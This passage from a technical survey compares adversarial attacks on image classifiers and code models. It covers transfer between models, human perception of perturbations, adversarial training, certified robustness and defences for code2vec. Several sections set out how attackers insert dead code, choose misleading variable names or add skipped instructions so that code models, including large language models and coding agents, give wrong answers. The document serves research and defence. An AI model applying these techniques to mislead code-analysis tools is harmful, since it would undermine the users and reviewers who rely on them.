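In both domains, an attacker can keep the model's weights fixed and calculate the gradient, which measures how the output changes with the input. Wang and colleagues use gradients to choose new pieces of names, much as DAMP uses them to choose whole names. Five rounds of this search, with a small bonus for pieces close to words in the query, raised the similarity score for over 97% of query-program pairs, as measured on the same model used for the search.

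Gradient-based attacks work on both image classifiers and code models, but this is weak evidence that their failures have the same cause. An attacker can use the gradient to find a weak point in any smooth model, whatever caused the weakness. Some of the most effective attacks in both domains don't use gradients.

A more telling similarity is that one irrelevant element can outweigh the rest of the input. A printed patch made a classifier label a banana "toaster", and one unused variable made code2vec label a sorting method `escape` with a probability of 100%. Both kinds of model can also be highly confident in wrong answers, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause because both are usually trained with a loss that rewards confident answers. Wrong answers also aren't always confident, since the one-pixel attack on ImageNet produced them with an average probability of only 23%.

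Attacks on compiled programs test whether misleading names are needed to fool a code model. Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fool Me If You Can*, studied six models that compare functions in machine code, which consists of processor instructions and has no variable names. They tried to make one of these models, BinShot, judge two unrelated functions similar. At the start of one function, they inserted a block of instructions that the processor always skips. They built the block one instruction at a time. At each step, they sampled candidates from the kinds of instruction found in the other function and kept the one that raised BinShot's similarity score most.

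With up to 100 inserted instructions, the attack succeeded in 98.9% to 100% of cases, depending on the function it imitated. Successful attacks needed about 15 instructions on average. Irrelevant code can therefore determine a model's output even when it contains no misleading names. This considerably weakens the case that image and code failures have separate causes.

The inserted instructions also seem to change how BinShot treats the rest of the function. In one example, Uhm and colleagues estimated how much each instruction contributed to the similarity score. Four instructions that the attack had not changed lowered the score before the insertion and raised it afterwards. The researchers warn that different methods of estimating these contributions can give conflicting results.

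However, other tests of code models suggest that some failures depend on how each model reads a program. Reordering blocks of instructions reduced BinShot's recall, the share of matching functions it recognized, from 0.97 to 0.04. Recall for each of the other five models fell by less than 0.07. Two of them, Genius and Gemini, use a graph of the possible paths through a function, which this reordering hardly affects. But when an obfuscation tool restructured those paths, recall fell by more than 0.6 for both, while BinShot remained fairly robust. Image classifiers usually start from the same grid of pixels, so they have no close equivalent of this source of error.

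### What each explanation predicts about transfer

A better test is whether a change made for one model or input also causes errors on another. If errors are common simply because the input space has many dimensions, two models could have them in different parts of that space. The geometric explanation therefore predicts that changes will transfer between models only if the models' decision boundaries are also similar. The linear version predicts transfer if the networks learn similar weights.

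The non-robust features explanation predicts that input changes that cause errors in one model will tend to cause errors in others trained on similar data, because the models are likely to learn the same useful but fragile features. If code models fail because they rely on the meaning of names, their errors should transfer particularly well, since a name that one model associates with loading data should have the same association in another.

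In the superposition explanation, transfer depends on how each network arranges its features. Stevinson and colleagues show that if one network's arrangement is a rotated copy of another's, the best attack on both is the same. In their formula, the change to the evidence for class $i$ in an attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to

$$v_i \cdot (v_k - v_j),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for class $i$. Rotating all the directions together leaves these products unchanged, so the weights of the two networks can look completely different and the attack will still transfer.

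One experiment measured how often attacks on one small network also worked on another, using 45 pairs of networks for each of three kinds of artificial data. When features appeared independently, the networks arranged them in different ways and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features appeared in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and neighbouring classes tended to appear together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

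These rates come from networks designed to have superposition, so they don't show how much superposition contributes to transfer between ordinary image classifiers. However, the overlaps in Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers were also similar across training runs, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10, depending on layer width.

Superposition and non-robust features can both explain why attacks transfer between models trained on similar data. Testing whether an attack transfers can separate errors that models share from faults in a single model, but it can't easily distinguish between these two explanations.

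### Transfer between image classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between digit classifiers trained on separate halves of MNIST. Changes just large enough to fool one network caused an error rate of 5% to 8% on a network trained on the other half, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of similar size. When they made the changes about two thirds larger, the error rate rose to between 22% and 50%, so transfer depends heavily on whether the attacker stops at the smallest change that works. In Nakkiran's later test on CIFAR-10, PGD with the full budget of 8/255 transferred to a new network 52% of the time.

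In 2017, Liu and colleagues tested whether attacks made for one network also worked on others, using larger networks trained on ImageNet. Untargeted attacks often worked on networks of a different design. Targeted attacks often caused errors too, but the second network rarely gave the answer the attacker wanted. Attacks optimized against several networks at once produced that answer on another network much more often.

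This fits the idea that perturbations work partly through evidence that networks share and partly by exploiting faults specific to one network. If a perturbation contained only real evidence for the target class, the second network should have chosen that class more often. Attacking several networks at once favours changes that affect all of them.

A perturbation can also transfer from one picture to another. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker can add to almost any photograph. The patterns changed each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels, yet they changed the answers of six ImageNet networks on about 78% to 94% of new photographs, depending on the network. A pattern made for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the answers of each of the other five networks.

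The attacker computes the pattern once and doesn't need to know which photograph it will be added to. This is hard to explain if each adversarial example depends on an accident near one picture. Many pictures must share directions in which a small change can cause an error.

### A reusable line of code

Yefet and colleagues compare the line `int introsorter = 0;` to an adversarial patch, which makes an image classifier give the same answer for different images. The line is the closest equivalent they found in code. Adding it to two methods made code2vec name both `sort`, although it had named them correctly before, with probabilities of 77% and 87%. In preliminary tests, dead code worked about equally well wherever they placed it in a method.

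Such lines were exceptions. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that code attacks transfer between models such as GNN-FiLM and GGNN, and they left the question open. *A Small Leak Sinks All* (Li and Tang, 2025) wrongly cites their work as having identified perturbations that transfer between models.

The negative transfer result is only limited evidence that code models differ from image classifiers. DAMP stops at the first name that works, and Szegedy and colleagues' smallest changes to images of digits hardly transferred either. Untargeted attacks on GNN-FiLM succeeded only 16% of the time, leaving relatively few successful examples to test on another model.

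The result also weakens the simplest argument that image and code failures have separate causes. If an adversarial name worked because of its ordinary meaning, it should also have misled other models trained on the same programs. The gibberish name `scsqbhj` is more likely to exploit a fault in one model.

### Later evidence from code models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, found that changes designed to fool a small code model could also fool much larger language models. The small model had 48 million parameters and predicted the names of Python functions. The attack could change up to five places in a function by renaming things, replacing true-or-false values, or adding print statements and dead code. The researchers gave the altered functions to the larger models, which had to choose the right name from a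 list of 500.

The table gives each model's accuracy on 1,000 unaltered functions that the small model had named correctly, and the percentage of its own correct answers that became wrong after the attack.

| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model under attack | 100% | 44.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude-Instant-1 | 47.4% | 25.1% |
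| Claude-2 | 59.6% | 23.0% |
| CodeLlama | 9.0% | 53.3% |

The CodeLlama result is based on only about 90 correct answers, and Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on it. The other results suggest substantial transfer, especially since more than half of the attacks had failed against the small model.

But the table doesn't compare these edits with random ones of the same kinds, so it doesn't show how many errors required edits chosen for the small model. Some answers were also unstable without an attack. When the researchers added examples of altered code to GPT-4's prompt as a defence, it gave wrong answers for about 8% of the unaltered functions it had previously named correctly.

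Wang and colleagues provide newer evidence from code search. Names found with CodeT5+ or another small model also worked on larger models, including closed ones such as Voyage-code-3 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Changes that raised the similarity score more on the small model also tended to raise it more on the others. Across the models tested, the attack lowered mean reciprocal rank by up to 77 percentage points. This measure is the average across queries of one divided by the position of the correct result, so a correct result in fourth place scores 0.25.

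These attacks favoured, by design, names close to words in the query, so shared word meanings could explain much of the transfer. *NameTrap* (2026) also reports that misleading names made with one language model often affect coding agents that use another, although success varies widely between models.

Li and Tang tested changes with less meaningful names. They inserted code such as `if False:` followed by an unused variable with a number in its name, along with empty print statements and comments. They used older code models to choose what kinds of insertion to make and where, without access to the models they were trying to fool. Their highest success rate against language models for code was 64%. The places in a program where insertions most affected one model correlated surprisingly little with those that most affected another, so models can share a weakness to inserted code without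 being sensitive to it in the same places.

Uhm and colleagues' results on machine code suggest more limited transfer. They took functions altered to fool BinShot and tested them on the other five models. On average across the ten functions that the attack imitated, Trex judged about 14% of the unrelated pairs to be similar, and Asm2Vec about 10%. The averages for Genius, Gemini and SAFE were between 2.7% and 3.9%. Some of these errors would have occurred without the attack, and the study gives no error rates for the same pairs before the alteration.

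Uhm and colleagues say the attack transfers strongly to Trex because Trex's design is similar to BinShot's. But Trex's error rate ranged from 0.3% to 32% depending on the function being imitated, far below the attack's success rate on BinShot. A similar design may help an attack transfer, but it doesn't ensure transfer.

### Whether the early difference still holds

Code attacks can transfer between models, even to much larger ones, so transfer no longer separates them from image attacks. The rates depend on the task, and the comparisons often lack good controls. There is better evidence that a single change works across more inputs for images than for code. One faint pattern can change a classifier's answers for most photographs. Code edits have mostly been specific to one program, with a few exceptions such as the reusable line in Yefet and colleagues' study. The later studies mostly test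 the same altered program on another model, so they don't settle whether one edit could work on most programs.

The evidence suggests that image and code failures share several causes. Some perturbations use features that other models also recognize, such as the name `load_fast` or the patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled pictures. Others exploit faults in one model, as Nakkiran's perturbations did and `scsqbhj` probably does. Code models also have weaknesses that come from how they convert a program into an input.

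An experiment with meaningless names could test how far image and code failures share a cause. Researchers would train code models on separate sets of programs, then attack one model using only made-up names that contain no recognizable words. They would allow the same number of renamings in every program and, for comparison, put random made-up names in the same places. If the names chosen to fool the first model also fooled the others much more often than the random names did, ordinary word meaning could not explain why the attack transfers.

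One test would be to train a new model on programs altered with meaningless names, labeled with the wrong answers the original model gave. If the new model could classify ordinary programs, the meaningless names must have contained evidence that also occurs in real code, just as perturbations of pictures contain evidence that also occurs in real pictures. If it could not, but a model trained the same way on programs with meaningful names could, the case for separate causes would be much stronger.

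## Whether people make the same errors

Calling a classifier's answer an error assumes that the same change would not affect a person. The claim that a model's representation is alien depends even more on this assumption. If people also saw a gibbon in the altered picture of a panda, either the change would be an illusion that affects both people and the model, or the picture would now show a gibbon.

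People are the only judges of the right answer for photographs. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that an adversarial example has to cause a mistake, because if it only had to cause a disagreement with people, then by definition none could fool a person. They take the right answer to be the label that people give the unaltered picture, and rely on people with no time limit to confirm that this label still fits the altered one, so only people with limited time can be wrong by this standard.

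### A glimpse of an altered picture

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that interrupt further processing. The participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. To make perturbations that might transfer to people, the researchers attacked ten networks at once and gave them an extra layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 32 brightness levels, four times the usual limit. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size but misaligned it with the picture.

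Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on altered pictures than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate on altered pictures than on the controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appear to be the same data, with matching group sizes, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They estimate that the altered pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that had not been used to make them.

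In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the class the image had been altered towards more often than chance, which a loss of picture quality alone can't explain. But the bias was statistically significant only in their quicker answers.

Veerabadran and colleagues also gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. The participants got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The researchers acknowledge that some of the effect may come from perturbations that hide useful parts of a picture.

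### A slight bias is not a wrong answer

Veerabadran and colleagues then reduced the maximum pixel change to between 2 and 16 levels and removed the time limit. In one of three such experiments, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture, each altered towards a different class. For example, they might see two copies of an omelette picture, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to choose the one that looked more like a cat. Other trials asked which looked more like a truck, so a general preference for one copy couldn't produce the result.

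With a perturbation budget of 2 levels, people chose the predicted copy in 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations. People's bias toward the predicted copy grew with the budget and appeared for all four pairs of target classes.

The forced-choice result is good evidence that people are sensitive to very small adversarial changes, but nobody in the experiment mistook an omelette for a cat. When people had to name single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. In the forced choice, both copies show the same omelette, so people have only the perturbations to guide their answer. In an ordinary attack, the network still has the object's main features to go on and gives the wrong answer anyway.

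*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments in which a total of 1,800 people guessed how image classifiers had labeled images. The first used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet labels as objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". Given AlexNet's label and a random one from the same set, people picked AlexNet's 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, these patterns don't show any object, so they have no correct label that AlexNet could have changed to a wrong one.

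A later experiment used 100 altered handwritten digits. People had to pick which digit, other than the original, the machine had identified in each image. For 73% of the images, they chose the machine's answer more often than chance, but this figure doesn't measure how much more often. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and highly variable, and attributed much of it to educated guesses from features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of pictures and labels, agreement fell almost to chance.

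Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, but they add that this may reflect the limits of eyes and screens rather than of human concepts. They also distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier has to pick a label from its list and can't express the difference.

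### When the picture changes for people too

How much these changes affect people depends heavily on which network the attacker uses to make them. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The largest changes in the main comparison had an L2 size of 30, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 brightness levels. When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make these changes, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes were meant to make people see a specific different animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

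Changes of the same size made with a standard network hardly affected people, and neither did random noise. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing doesn't explain the result. People still resisted the changes better than a second adversarially trained network did, and a change typically had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on them.

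The changes to the images had an L2 norm about two and a half times that of changing every value by 8/255, the usual limit, so these results don't show that people make errors within that limit. It is also unclear whether people's answers were errors, because an attack on a robust network often adds recognizable parts of the target animal to the image. If a viewer with plenty of time also sees the new animal, the original label is no longer correct.

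Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that people can make the same errors within the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their best adversarially trained network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the altered versions.

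The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures, or 28%, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others showed no clear object.

The three people averaged about 64% correct on the altered pictures, about 25% lower than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, but this assumes that they would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, which nobody tested. Three members of one team are also a very small sample. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, so alterations of the same size may change fewer answers on larger photographs.

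Even so, the result undermines the general reason for treating 8/255 as safe, because some permitted changes do alter what people see. In those cases, the standard test marks a network wrong for giving the same answer as people. This affects the most robust networks most, because attacks on standard networks usually add what looks like noise. But 1,902 of the 2,629 pictures remained valid, so most of this network's failures were still errors by human standards.

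### Slower readers and misled readers

For code, the comparable human error would be a programmer misled by a changed name. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) asked nine professional developers to explain Java methods from widely used libraries, with the method names removed. For every method, some developers saw the original variable names, while the others first saw single letters and then saw the real names in two stages.

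For three of the six methods, replacing names with letters slowed people down but didn't lead them to a wrong final answer. Developers who saw the original names understood `indexOfAny` in 2 to 7 minutes, while those who began with letters took 12.5 to 22 minutes.

Two other methods contained misleading names. `replaceChars` replaces individual characters, but its parameter names, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, led two of the four developers who saw them from the start to think it replaced one whole string with another. In `abbreviateMiddle`, an integer is named `targetSting`, a misspelling that suggests text. One developer who saw the original names gave up after 21 minutes, and another reached a wrong answer. Every developer who first saw letters in place of the names got both methods right.

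Meaningless names therefore slowed these developers down, and misleading names led some of them to a wrong answer. The groups were tiny, however, and the developers who began with letters also saw the misleading names before the end, so their advantage may have come from forming a first impression without them. The names came from real software, and an attacker could presumably find more misleading ones.

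Larger experiments have mostly measured speed. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, had 72 professional C# developers look for defects in code whose variables were named with letters, abbreviations or words. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found a logic error about 14% faster with descriptive names, but were no faster at finding a syntax error. *Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017) reports that variable names did not significantly affect developers' ability to modify code.

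A programmer who distrusts a name can trace the code on paper, as some developers in Avidan and Feitelson's study did, or run it. Running the sorting method on a few numbers would show what it does, whatever its array is called. Code2vec can't check its answer in either way, so a misleading name that might only delay a programmer can determine the model's answer.

In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) gave programmers and language models clean and confusing programs and concluded that similar code confuses both. They then used a language model to find passages likely to confuse people. Confusion suggests difficulty, but a confused reader may still reach the right answer.

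*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) finds that models are sensitive to confusing names and placeholders, but it does not claim that people are categorically different. It notes that misleading names can give programmers false first impressions too. Programmers also normally have documentation, a browser and other tools, while the experiment deliberately limited what the models could use.

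### What a fair comparison needs

These studies differ in viewing time, task and budget, so they can't be combined into a single figure for how much better people resist attacks. Showing a picture for only 63 milliseconds limits the brain's use of feedback, which makes the brain more like a network that processes a picture in one pass, but people also become worse at recognizing ordinary pictures. A fair test would give people and networks the same options and the same range of budgets. It would also use several viewing times and measure accuracy on unaltered pictures at each.

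Nobody can compute a gradient for a person, so every experiment on people is a transfer attack. People should therefore be compared with a network that the attacker hasn't used, as in the 85.3% result. Even then, people may have weaknesses that no attack on a network would find.

Predicting a program's output is a suitable task for code, because running the program gives the correct answer. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) uses this task with short programs, some with function and variable names drawn at random from other people's code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) uses data from people who read obfuscated programs to study whether language models have difficulty with the same ones, though it warns that predicting output is an imperfect measure of understanding.

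Random names in code can mislead, but they don't test the effect of the most misleading names an attacker could choose. A better comparison would give people and models the same programs, with names chosen to fool a model outside the study. Researchers should let both groups run the code or neither, and should record time taken separately from wrong answers.

### Consequences for the three explanations

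The geometric explanation allows for people making these errors too. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that, in a space with many dimensions, any classifier that makes mistakes on noisy inputs must have adversarial examples, whether it is a human or a machine. But this argument doesn't predict that people and networks will have the same adversarial examples. The results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that they have more in common after the network is adversarially trained. Adversarial training also brings the dimension of a network's classes closer to that of natural pictures.

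The slight human bias fits the second explanation better, because a perturbation that exploited an accident in one network shouldn't push people towards the chosen class. Faults in a single network also can't explain the gap between 52% and 85.3%, because the 85.3% is for a network that the attack hadn't used. Networks seem to share evidence that people barely use, so "features that people ignore" may be too strong a description.

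However, some of that evidence may be robust. A perturbation could contain faint traces of ordinary shapes, as in Goh's criticism of the relabelling experiment. Veerabadran and colleagues found some support for this when 396 people compared perturbations from two kinds of network. The perturbations from a self-attention network contained more edges, and people preferred them as examples of the target class.

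Superposition can explain the human results only if the overlaps between features reflect real similarities, since a brain wouldn't share a network's accidental overlaps. Accidental overlaps are still a good candidate explanation for perturbations that affect networks but not people.

In code, Avidan and Feitelson's results suggest that misleading names cause programmers to make some of the same errors as models. Programmers are less likely to share the errors caused by a gibberish name such as `scsqbhj`, which would probably slow them down rather than point them to the wrong variable.

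## Whether training against attacks removes the weakness

A developer can train a model on adversarial examples until it learns to resist them. If this removed the weakness with few drawbacks, the cause would be ordinary training, which doesn't prepare a model for attacks. If resistance always reduces accuracy or requires a much larger network, the cause is the task itself or the way networks represent their inputs.

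### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training data. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues proposed lowering the average loss after an attack:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} J(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the loss after the most damaging permitted change. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst loss over the training pictures and their labels. For the outer minimum, the developer searches for the weights $\theta$ that make this average as small as possible.

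Each training step starts by running projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current weights to alter the training pictures. The model is then trained on the altered pictures with their original labels. This changes the weights, so PGD has to run again to attack the new ones. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, so each update took eight gradient calculations instead of one.

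"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training, but only 3.5% under the PGD attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87.3%. A network with layers a tenth as wide lost more accuracy on unaltered pictures, falling from 92.7% to 79.4%. On MNIST, the smallest networks learned to classify unaltered digits with ordinary training, but adversarial training made them give every digit the same label. A network therefore needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify only unaltered pictures correctly.

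Training against a single gradient step saves time. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step training with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. At a budget of 8/255, a one-step method called N-FGSM reached 22.7% robust accuracy and PGD training reached 23.8%. At 32/255, N-FGSM fell to 0% and PGD training to 4.1%. One-step training with a correction designed for it reached 3.5%.

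### Why most other defences failed

Many researchers tried to avoid these drawbacks by cleaning up the input, adding randomness or changing the network's design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, as defensive distillation had. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the other partly.

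A defence might round every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the network classifies the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the slope is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the picture. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the network's answer but ignore it when computing the slopes. Rounding changes the picture only slightly, so these slopes are close enough to guide the attack.

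Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not hide the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its claimed robustness. Later defences often still hid the gradient. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried to design attacks against them. According to the RobustBench website, which counts more than 3,000 papers on the topic, it is still unclear which approaches make models more robust and which only appear to.

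### The best scores and their price

The table lists the top network in each RobustBench ranking, as *VanillaBench* reported in July 2026. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. The last column gives the highest accuracy on the same pictures among networks trained without robust training.

| Pictures | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network |
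|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network by Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% under the same test, and the best network of 2023 scored 71.07%. This is progress, but an attacker can still make the 2023 network misclassify about a quarter of the pictures with changes that rarely mislead people.

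The last column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary networks often have newer designs than the robust ones. *VanillaBench* therefore also compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were less accurate on unaltered pictures by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. With the smaller L2 budget on CIFAR-10, the average gap was 3.5 points.

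The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable because all 30 networks have an exact match. About half of the matches across the four rankings use a similar network instead of an exact match. For example, *VanillaBench* compares the large WideResNet-70-16 with a smaller related network, which probably understates the accuracy lost in making a network robust. About a quarter of the robust networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also trained on extra data.

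Whether this price is unavoidable is a matter of dispute. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which it is. One feature matches the label with probability $p$ and resists attack. Many others each carry a faint trace of the label, and together they predict it almost perfectly, but a small change can reverse them all. Any classifier that is right on a share $1 - \delta$ of ordinary inputs then has a robust accuracy of at most

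$$\frac{p}{1 - p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the robust feature has 95% ordinary and robust accuracy.

Yao-Yuan Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between pictures of different classes in several standard collections, including CIFAR-10. Except for a few mislabelled or duplicate pictures, those distances were more than twice the largest change an attack is usually allowed to make. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on these pictures in principle. This doesn't mean that training can find such a classifier, or that the classifier would also work on new pictures.

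### What more computing can buy

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on network size and on the amount and quality of training images, many of which came from image generators. They fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the results and used them to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more data. Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, almost three points above the previous record. Another beat the previous record with 20% less computing for training and 70% less for classifying each image.

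The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise ever more slowly and level off at about 90%, close to Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate for people. Getting much beyond the team's own record by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computing. The predicted limit is uncertain because the formulas extrapolate far beyond any network the team trained.

The record has since risen by only 1.6 points, to the 75.28% in the table. Amini and colleagues achieved this in 2024 by modifying a trained network of the same design, a WideResNet-94-16. Their method, MeanSparse, replaces internal values that are close to their average with the average, so small variations that an attacker might exploit do not reach the next layer. This also flattens the gradient at those values, so part of the gain could be gradient masking, although AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradient.

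The newest network that *VanillaBench* found in RobustBench dates from 2024. Two years without a new entry are consistent with the prediction of slow progress, but researchers may also have moved on to other problems. Salvatore and colleagues found that training against attacks has not brought the dimension of networks' class regions down to that of natural pictures. The evidence on whether such training reduces superposition is mixed.

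### A guarantee against every attack within a radius

A high AutoAttack score means only that four attacks failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a way to prove that no attack of a given size can succeed. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each one and answers with the most common class:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

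Here $f$ is the original network, $g$ is the smoothed classifier, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. If the top class wins with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class has probability at most $p_B$, the answer stays the same for every change with an L2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The proof relies on overlap. A small change to the picture shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly, so most noisy copies of the altered picture could also have come from the original. This limits how much the votes can shift, for any network. If "cat" wins 90% of the votes at $\sigma = 0.5$ and no other class can win more than 10%, the radius is 0.64.

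Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. They also trained the network on noisy pictures, because an ordinary network classifies them badly. On ImageNet, 49% of the smoothed classifier's answers were both correct and certified for an L2 radius of 0.5.

This radius is small, equivalent to changing each of a photograph's 150,528 values by a third of a brightness level. The usual ImageNet budget, a change of 4/255 to every value, has an L2 size of 6.1, about twelve times as large. Adding more noise gives larger radii but lowers accuracy, because it also hides detail that the network uses.

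A certificate doesn't cover changes beyond its radius, which include most rotations and stickers. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. Keeping the same answer is a mistake if the first answer was wrong or if the change alters what people see, as in Tramèr and colleagues' tests with digits.

### Five defences for code2vec

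Yefet and colleagues tested several defences on code2vec, which predicts method names. For adversarial training, they added the loss on an altered copy of each program to the loss on the original and minimized the sum. They made each copy with one gradient step of their own attack, DAMP. This made training about three times slower.

The next table shows F1 without an attack, and the percentage of correct answers that survived untargeted attacks.

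| Defence | F1 without attack | Survived renaming | Survived an added variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | about 22% |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80% | 99.33% |
| Fine-tuning on adversarial examples | 85.12 | 13.59% | 31.07% |
| Outlier detection | 97.92 | 74.35% | 96.73% |
| Vocabulary of only 10,000 names | 92.66 | 6.56% | 31.13% |

Adversarial training probably reduces accuracy even less than the table suggests, because any retrained model loses a little accuracy on this test. Fine-tuning on similar examples did much worse. It consisted of one pass over only altered programs after normal training had finished. The model lost accuracy on ordinary programs and gained little protection, so the timing and mix of examples seem to matter a great deal.

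Outlier detection needs no retraining. It masks only the most unusual variable name, and only if that name's distance from the others exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold gives more protection but reduces F1. The defence looks better than adversarial training in the table, but the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did could search only among names whose distance is below the threshold.

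The detector sometimes failed even without such an attacker. When the attack tried to make code2vec answer `load`, outlier detection raised the share of failed renaming attacks only from 56% to 60%, compared with 88% for adversarial training, possibly because names that suggest loading fit in well with the rest of many programs. Masking every name leaves an attacker nothing to rename, but reduces accuracy more.

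### Training against combined edits

An attacker can also combine renaming with other edits. Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted the min-max objective to code by replacing the pixel change with a sequence $q$ of $k$ edits:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{q \in Q_k} J(\theta, q(x), y)\Big].$$

Eight kinds of edit can form 32,768 sequences of five, too many to try at every training step, so the researchers trained against one edit at a time. They also prepared the edited programs in advance, leaving a blank wherever an edit needs a name or a piece of text. During training, they only had to use the gradient to choose what goes in the blank.

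One study tested how well code2seq and seq2seq, which reads a program as a sequence of name fragments, predicted method names in four collections of Java and Python code. On one Python collection, a single edit lowered the F1 of an ordinarily trained seq2seq model from 28.9 to 16.2. After adversarial training, the model's F1 was 36.2 without an attack and 32.2 with one.

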